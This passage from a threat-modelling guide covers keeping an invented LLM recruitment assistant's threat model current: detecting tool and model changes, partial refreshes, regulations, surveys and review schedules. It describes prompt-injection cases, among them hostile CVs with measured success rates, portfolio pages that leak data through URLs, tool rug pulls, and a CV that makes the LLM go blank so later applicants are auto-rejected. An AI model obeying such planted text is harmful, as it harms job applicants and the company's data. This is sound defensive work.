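Version pinning means requesting one dated version of an LLM, tool or package instead of the newest. It prevents the most common unexpected changes. The team can pin a tool fully by running a reviewed copy on its own servers. An outside service can still change without changing its version name, and providers eventually retire old versions.

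Checks in the release pipeline, the automated steps between a code change and its release, catch the company's own changes. The invented company's pipeline compares the hash of the system prompt, the list of tools and the accounts' rights with the baseline record, and stops the release if any of them has changed and nobody has updated the record. Outside changes can happen between releases, so the application also hashes every tool's name, description and parameters at the start of each session, and refuses to run if one has changed. *ETDI* proposes a more general remedy, in which suppliers sign each version of a tool's definition and any change requires new approval.

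A hash of a tool's description will miss a backdoor in the tool itself. *ProbeID* compares a tool's answers with earlier ones before allowing it to run. In a simulated rug pull across 16 tasks, this check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. Such checks also raise false alarms. By day 69, ten tools appeared to have changed, but three of those apparent changes came from the researchers' own test setup.

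For hosted LLMs, *Evaluation Blindness* notes that error rates will not reveal a silent update, because the changed LLM still returns valid answers. Teams have to monitor the answers themselves, such as their length and similarity to earlier ones, and may still need days or weeks to notice. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that searches for prompts on which even a tiny change to the model alters the answers, then repeats those prompts at intervals. The paper puts the cost at one-thirtieth of the alternatives and reports trying the method on 131 services from 34 providers. A small company could instead score the same 20 honest CVs every morning and rerun its security tests if the scores shift.

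Some vendors say their products track changes to an application. Apiiro advertises that its product automatically compares threat models with the software as built, according to Help Net Security's *Apiiro introduces AI Threat Modeling to identify risks before code exists*. ThreatModeler says NexusAI identifies changes in a system's design and proposes updates for people to review, according to Help Net Security's *ThreatModeler NexusAI tracks architectural changes and proposes security updates*. Neither announcement gives the share of changes the product catches. A tool that reads a company's code would also have no obvious way to detect that a provider had replaced the LLM.

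### A partial refresh, step by step

Once the team knows that something has changed, it can redo only the affected parts:

1. **Compare.** Put the baseline record beside the current state, taken from the running application's logs and account settings, not from design documents.
2. **Mark.** Find every verdict, leaf, abuse case and row that cites a changed entry. Mark rows that depend on them too, such as a risk score that uses a leaf's likelihood.
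3. **Redo.** Work through the marked parts in the order diagram, impact ratings, abuse cases, trees, technique walk, so that later steps use corrected facts.
4. **Test.** Rerun all tests of ordinary code, since they take minutes. Rerun the tests that depend on the LLM if the LLM, the prompt or anything the LLM reads has changed, and include new attacks.
5. **Sign.** Recalculate the score at the root of each tree and ask whoever accepted the old risk to accept the new one. Save the new baseline with its date and keep the old one.

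### Three changes to the invented assistant

In December the provider releases a new version of the LLM, and the invented company wants to switch to it. The switch changes only one entry in the baseline record. The team marks leaf 1a (instructions in a CV), the leaves for mixing up applicants, and the test in RA-2 that compares CVs differing only in dates. The 30 old hostile CVs for leaf 1a now succeed in 2 of 300 runs, and none works more than once in ten, so the leaf passes its threshold. The security specialist then writes ten more CVs against the new version, and one works six times out of ten. The leaf therefore fails, its likelihood stays high, and the scores at the root don't change.

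The rerun also shows that the new version gives honest CVs slightly lower scores. The company therefore keeps the old version for posts that are already open, so that the same version assesses every applicant for a job.

Recruiters want the assistant to look at candidates' online portfolios, which requires a web-browsing tool. The tool reads pages that applicants control, and it can leak other people's data by including it in a web address it requests. This gives attackers one more way in and one more way to get data out, so Branch A of the data theft tree grows from 2 × 4 = 8 paths to 3 × 5 = 15.

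The browser tool also conflicts with the one-way switch that the company was considering, which closes every exit once the LLM has read a CV. The assistant finds the portfolio's address in the CV, so the switch would disable the browser before the assistant could open the portfolio. The team therefore has ordinary code take the address from a field in the application form and fetch the page before the session starts. The code refuses addresses inside the company's network. The LLM gets the page's text but no browser, and the attack tree has 3 × 4 = 12 paths.

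In the walkthrough, the indirect injection entry gains the portfolio page as an attack vector, and its verdict stays open. Row T-1 needs a wider control because the recruiter who checks a CV doesn't see the portfolio, and an applicant can edit the page after the LLM has read it. The recruiter is therefore now shown the saved text that the LLM received. The team can't rely on the zero success rate that Anthropic measured for Fable 5.1 in 110 browser scenarios, because Anthropic tested its own product with all its safeguards on. Without them, 2.6% of attempts succeeded, and attacks worked in ten of the scenarios.

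**Automatic rejection.** Management proposes that the assistant reject anyone who scores below 40 without a recruiter reading the CV. The LLM, the tools and the paths in the data theft tree stay the same. T-1 changes completely, because its control is a recruiter who reads each CV before an interview, and under the new rule nobody reads the CVs of people the assistant rejects. A false rule planted by one applicant, or a mix-up between two people with the same name, could now end someone's application unnoticed.

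The head of recruitment had accepted T-1's score of 6 on the assumption that a person would look, so the acceptance lapses. The threat model now includes a full abuse case for the applicant who sends many versions of a CV under different names, because quick rejections would show which versions fail. It is harder to find a control that protects honest applicants from wrongful rejection. Reviewing a sample of rejections would show how often the assistant is wrong, but would help only the people in the sample. The company decides that the assistant may suggest rejections, but a recruiter must confirm each one.

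### When changes interact

A partial refresh is reliable only if the unmarked rows are still right. They can be wrong when two changes that are harmless alone cause harm together. Suppose the invented company switched to an LLM that often returns nothing when given suspicious text, as Fable 5 did in Reco's tests. Recruiters would see a blank score and read the CV themselves, so the team would record a minor nuisance. Suppose management then introduced automatic rejection. The team would review impact ratings and abuse cases but skip the LLM tests, because the LLM had not changed since the last refresh. If the code treated a blank score as zero, the assistant would reject everyone whose CV produced one.

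An applicant could exploit this because the assistant reads many CVs in one session. Text in one CV could make the LLM return nothing for the rest of the session, and the assistant would then reject the later applicants. The attack doesn't require a false score or a successful injection, only an LLM that returns nothing when it detects danger.

With k changes since the last full threat model, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of changes that could interact, which is 3 pairs for three changes and 45 for ten. The invented company therefore redoes the whole model if changes of two different kinds have built up, if a change removes or weakens a control that several rows share, or if the comparison with the baseline shows a difference nobody can explain. It compares the application with both the latest baseline and the one from the last full model, because each small edit in a series can look trivial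 next to the one before it.

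## How often to refresh: official requirements, practice and schedules

The invented company can catch many changes by comparing its recruitment assistant with the baseline record, but it will miss some, so it also needs a set date for reviewing the whole threat model, even when nothing seems to have changed. Official texts leave that date to the organisation, and many organisations model an application once and rarely revisit it.

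### What official texts require

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) uses "shall" for what an organisation must do to follow the Code and "should" for recommendations. Threat modelling "should include regular reviews and updates", but the Code sets no interval. Organisations *shall*, however, use threat modelling to address any security risk that arises when someone adds or updates a setting, at any stage of the system's life. A team that ignored a risky new setting would therefore be breaking the Code, even if it reviewed its threat model every month.

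The Code also covers a change of LLM. Organisations must rerun evaluations on any released model they plan to use, and developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. The Code's glossary is less helpful because it defines threat modelling as part of a system's design and development. A team that relied on this definition would stop threat modelling at launch, before most of the changes happen.

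The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* explains that "regularly" can mean continuously, daily or weekly for high-risk systems, and quarterly or yearly for lower-risk ones. In one of its examples, a company with a chatbot app formally reviews its threat model before each major deployment. The guide rates indirect prompt injection high for a chatbot used in recruitment and low for one that summarises internal documents. The low rating holds only as long as outsiders can't get text into those documents.

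ETSI, a European standards body, turned the Code into a standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). It repeats the Code's provisions on threat modelling almost word for word, including the glossary's definition. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard also builds on the secure AI guidelines of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA. Those guidelines date from November 2023 and 19 international partners have endorsed them, but they are advice. The standard isn't law either. EVS, the Estonian standards body, lists no EU directive or regulation in its catalogue entry for the standard (2025). A customer could still require a supplier to follow it by contract.

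In the United States, NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) adds AI-specific practices to the agency's general secure software framework. The publication covers both developing AI models and building them into other software, according to a summary by the Printer Working Group (2024), an industry standards group. It therefore applies to the invented company's developers, but its practices are recommendations, not legal duties.

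The EU's AI Act is binding, and its current text on risk management (the European Commission's *Article 9*) requires a "continuous iterative process" with "regular systematic review and updating" for high-risk AI systems. It doesn't set an interval. Risk management must account for foreseeable misuse and data collected after release, and testing must use thresholds defined in advance.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products, according to *AI Digital Omnibus regulation has been published*, a summary by the law firm Garrigues. Providers of high-risk systems will also need a plan for monitoring them after release. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for that plan by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments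 enter into force*. Providers of recruitment software may therefore have as little as three months to use them before the duties apply.

If the invented company were in the EU, it could not assume that the LLM's supplier would do this work. ETSI notes that a developer can count as a provider under the Act when it puts a system into service, which may apply here because the company built the assistant for its own recruiters. Its threat model would cover part of what Article 9 requires. But the article concerns risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so unfair rejections matter far more under it than a runaway cloud bill, which hardly counts.

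Some related documents do set fixed intervals. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, companies that develop AI models should review their audit policies "at least annually, or upon significant changes". That rule isn't about threat models, but its combination of a deadline and a trigger suits them well.

### What organisations do

Practitioners mostly agree with the official texts but don't manage to follow them. For *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (2023), Sion, Verreydt and Yskout of the Belgian university KU Leuven interviewed 13 people at seven large organisations between August 2022 and February 2023. The Dutch national cyber security centre funded the study and supplied the contacts, but the researchers carried it out independently. Interviewees overwhelmingly agreed that threat modelling needs periodic reassessment,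 yet the researchers concluded that it was "mostly a one-shot activity" and that teams seldom revisited their models.

The interviewees gave mundane explanations. Security teams were still working through a backlog of high-risk applications that had no threat model, and it was hard to find a time when everyone could meet. The design documents were nearly always out of date, so sessions began with people correcting the diagram. Several interviewees wanted software that would prompt a review after a change, but none of the organisations had built this into its release process.

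Seven organisations can't represent an industry, and the interviews took place before most companies had LLM applications. The sample probably makes practice look better than it is, because every organisation already did some threat modelling and most interviewees were advocates of it.

A larger survey had more favourable results. Security Compass' *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025) reports answers from 130 people, mostly in the United States, at companies with at least 500 developers. The consultancy Golfdale ran the survey for Security Compass, which sells software for identifying threats. About 45% said their company did threat modelling for every release, and the rest said it did so once a year or only for a product's first release. The share doing it for every release was highest among financial companies, at 60%, and lowest among car makers, at 11%.

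From the survey answers, Golfdale calculated that a threat model takes an average of more than 12 days of work, counting "hours" as 0.3 days, "days" as 3 and "weeks" as 15. For one of the five tasks, drawing up requirements, the average was 2.3 days, although 57% of respondents answered "minutes" or "hours". The 8% who answered "weeks" accounted for more than half of that average. A typical threat model therefore takes much less than 12 days. Even so, a company that releases software every week can't be doing a full one each time, so some of the 45% must mean a lighter check.

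Threat Modeling Connect, a community of practitioners backed by IriusRisk, another vendor, gathered answers from more than 60 organisations for its *2024-2025 State of Threat Modeling Report*. Most produced between 10 and 100 threat models a year, whatever their size or industry, but the report's headline figures don't separate new models from refreshed ones. The report also found that 52% of respondents had no regular reporting to management, which may help explain why refreshes slip, since managers who never see a threat model won't notice that it is out of date.

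### How long a threat model stays out of date

A simple calculation shows what a given interval costs in accuracy. Suppose changes that affect the threat model arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a month. The team reviews the model every T months, and each review brings it fully up to date. The chance that nothing has changed t months after a review is e^(−λt). Averaged over the whole interval, the share of time for which the model is out of date is:

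S = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

| Average rate of change | Weekly review | Monthly review | Quarterly review | Yearly review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 11% | 37% | 68% | 92% |
| One a quarter | 4% | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| One a year | 1% | 4% | 12% | 37% |

The share of time a threat model is outdated depends only on the product λT, so 37% appears in every row. If a team reviews as often as its application changes on average, its threat model is still outdated more than a third of the time. With an average of one change a month, the team would have to review about every six and a half days to bring that share below 10%.

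A team can estimate λ by counting the updates in its repository that altered an entry in the baseline record over the past six months. Changes by the LLM's provider probably add little, because the rate in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* works out at about one suspected change per service every 20 months. Most changes are the organisation's own, so they are easier to catch.

The formula leaves out several things:

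- It counts every change equally, so one wrong row in a record of forty has the same weight as a control that has stopped working. Being out of date isn't the same as being open to attack.
- Real changes often arrive together in one release. Several changes then share a single period of being out of date, so the true share is lower than the formula gives.
- Reviews are imperfect, and a team that misses a change in one review may miss it in the next.
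- Attackers improve even if the application stays the same.

The formula also assumes that the team waits for the next review, and a team that responds to changes as they happen does much better. Let c be the share of changes that the team's checks catch and d the time it takes to refresh the affected parts. The model is then up to date only if no caught change is waiting for its refresh and no missed change has occurred since the last full review. The share of time out of date is roughly:

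S ≈ 1 − e^(−cλd) × (1 − e^(−(1−c)λT)) / ((1−c)λT)

With one change a month, checks that catch 90% of changes, and a refresh within three days, the results are:

| Full review | Scheduled reviews only | Scheduled reviews and a refresh after each change caught |
|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months | 68% | 21% |
| Every 6 months | 83% | 31% |
| Every 12 months | 92% | 47% |

Most of what remains in the last column comes from the 10% of changes that the checks missed, which go uncorrected until the next full review. Catching them is the main reason to set a fixed review date. Improving the checks helps more than reviewing more often, though. If a team caught 99% of changes and reviewed once a year, its model would be out of date about 15% of the time, less than if it caught 90% and reviewed every quarter.

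### A schedule

The schedule below combines the requirements, the surveys and the calculation. No official text or survey prescribes it, and nobody has tested it.

| Trigger | What the team does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A material change that the company makes | Refreshes the affected parts | Before the change goes live |
| A material change by a provider or supplier | Refreshes the affected parts | Within three days |
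| A new ATLAS release | Gives a verdict on each new or rewritten technique | Within two weeks |
| A relevant incident elsewhere | Asks whether the attack would work here and, if it might, adds it as a test | Within a week |
| A fixed date set by risk | Redoes the whole threat model | Every 3, 6 or 12 months |

A change is material if a row in the threat model cites the part that changed, or if it adds something that no row mentions. Letting the recruiters' chat window display images is material because the data theft tree has a leaf for images, but changing the window's font isn't. Ordinary code can do most of this sorting if each row lists the baseline entries it depends on.

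Under this definition, even correcting a typing error in the system prompt is material. The amount of work depends on the rows affected, though, so for a typing error the company only reruns the automated tests that depend on the LLM, and no meeting is needed. The definition also gives a workable reading of the UK Code's provision on settings. Without it, teams would have to guess which settings matter.

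Three days may be too long if a supplier's change introduces a serious vulnerability. The Code recommends that organisations make sure they can restore a "known good state", and the invented company could use this to go back to the previous version of a tool. If a hosted LLM has changed without notice, there may be no previous version to restore. In that case, the company would switch off the assistant's email and calendar tools until the tests have run.

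ATLAS has lately grown by only about five techniques a month. At five minutes each, a monthly check takes about 25 minutes, plus any time spent on rewritten entries.

An incident is relevant if it involves the same LLM, tool or kind of control as the application. Mandiant's code-copying test, for example, is relevant to any team whose agent has a list of approved sites. The Implementation Guide has a similar case, in which an organisation hears that attackers have started to use emoticons to get past safety measures and builds a filter in response.

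The interval for a full redo depends on the worst harm the application could do and on whether a person stands in the way:

| Application | Full redo | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Could cause a high-impact harm without anyone approving the action | Every 3 months | Email assistant; recruitment assistant until its data theft routes are closed |
| Could cause a high-impact harm, but only if a person approves it | Every 6 months | Recruitment assistant afterwards |
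| Could not cause a high-impact harm | Every 12 months | Opening-hours chatbot |

The guide's "continuous, daily, or weekly" intervals for high-risk systems are much shorter than three months, but they cover every kind of regular action, including automated checks such as the invented company's comparison of tool descriptions. Those checks work without people rewriting attack trees every week.

These are maximum intervals, since interacting changes can force a full redo sooner. Each accepted risk should also expire on the date of the next full redo, so that the head of recruitment has to look at T-1's score again instead of leaving a signature in place for years.

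### The case against frequent refreshes

The most obvious objection to quarterly redos is the staff time they take. By the earlier planning estimate, a full threat model takes each participant about two working days. With four people and four redos a year, the invented company would spend 32 person-days on one application, not counting time to draw attack trees or fix problems. Redoing the model every six months would halve that. In the example with one change a month, the model would then be out of date 31% of the time instead of 21%, and a sensible manager might well choose the six-monthly schedule.

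Across a whole organisation, the number of specialists limits how often threat models can be refreshed. If a company with thirty LLM applications redid every model each quarter, it would produce 120 a year, more than most organisations in the Threat Modeling Connect survey complete. If ten of the thirty were on each of the three intervals, the total would be 70. The schedule is workable only if most applications are outside the top group, so an organisation that rates everything as high risk won't be able to keep to it.

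Drafting tools reduce the cost of a refresh less than their prices suggest, because experts still have to check the drafts. Regular modelling is a better reason to expect refreshes to get cheaper. Some of the people Sion and colleagues interviewed reported that teams were starting to model earlier and more regularly, and that their sessions had become shorter and simpler as a result. A team that returns to an application after three months mostly remembers it, whereas after two years it has to relearn the application first.

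Fatigue is harder to address. The interviewees found that teams lose interest in long sessions, and they preferred several sessions of about two hours. They were also wary of making threat modelling compulsory, and one warned that people under a compliance rule "will just not write stuff down anymore". A quarterly deadline encourages this. Someone can meet it by changing only the date at the top of the file, and a wrong record that looks current is worse than one that is visibly old.

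Most of the schedule follows events rather than the calendar, which helps prevent box-ticking because a developer who has just added a tool has a reason to update the threat model. The full redo is most prone to box-ticking. It can help to bring in someone who didn't work on the previous version and have them draw the data-flow diagram from the logs before opening the old one.

The most serious objection is that looking for new threats takes time away from dealing with known ones. Sion and colleagues found no strict process for following up results at any of the seven organisations, and what happened usually depended on what the product's owner thought was important that month. The invented company's data theft tree still has three open exits, and a fresh threat model next quarter would list the same three. The company should close them before redoing the threat model, but still refresh it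 for each material change.

It is also unclear whether refreshing prevents any attacks. Security Compass reports that threat modelling reduces risk by 61.4% on average, but the figure comes from its own survey, which doesn't compare companies that refresh their threat models with companies that don't. One of the Dutch interviewees called the value of threat modelling "an article of faith".

A team can find out whether its own refreshes are worth the time. At each full redo, it counts the material changes its checks caught since the last redo and those that only the redo found. If the checks caught nine and the redo found one more, c is about 90%. If two redos in a row find nothing new and the record still passes a spot check of five rows, the team can double the interval. If a redo finds a change that the checks missed, the team should work out why and keep the shorter interval until the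 checks would catch it.
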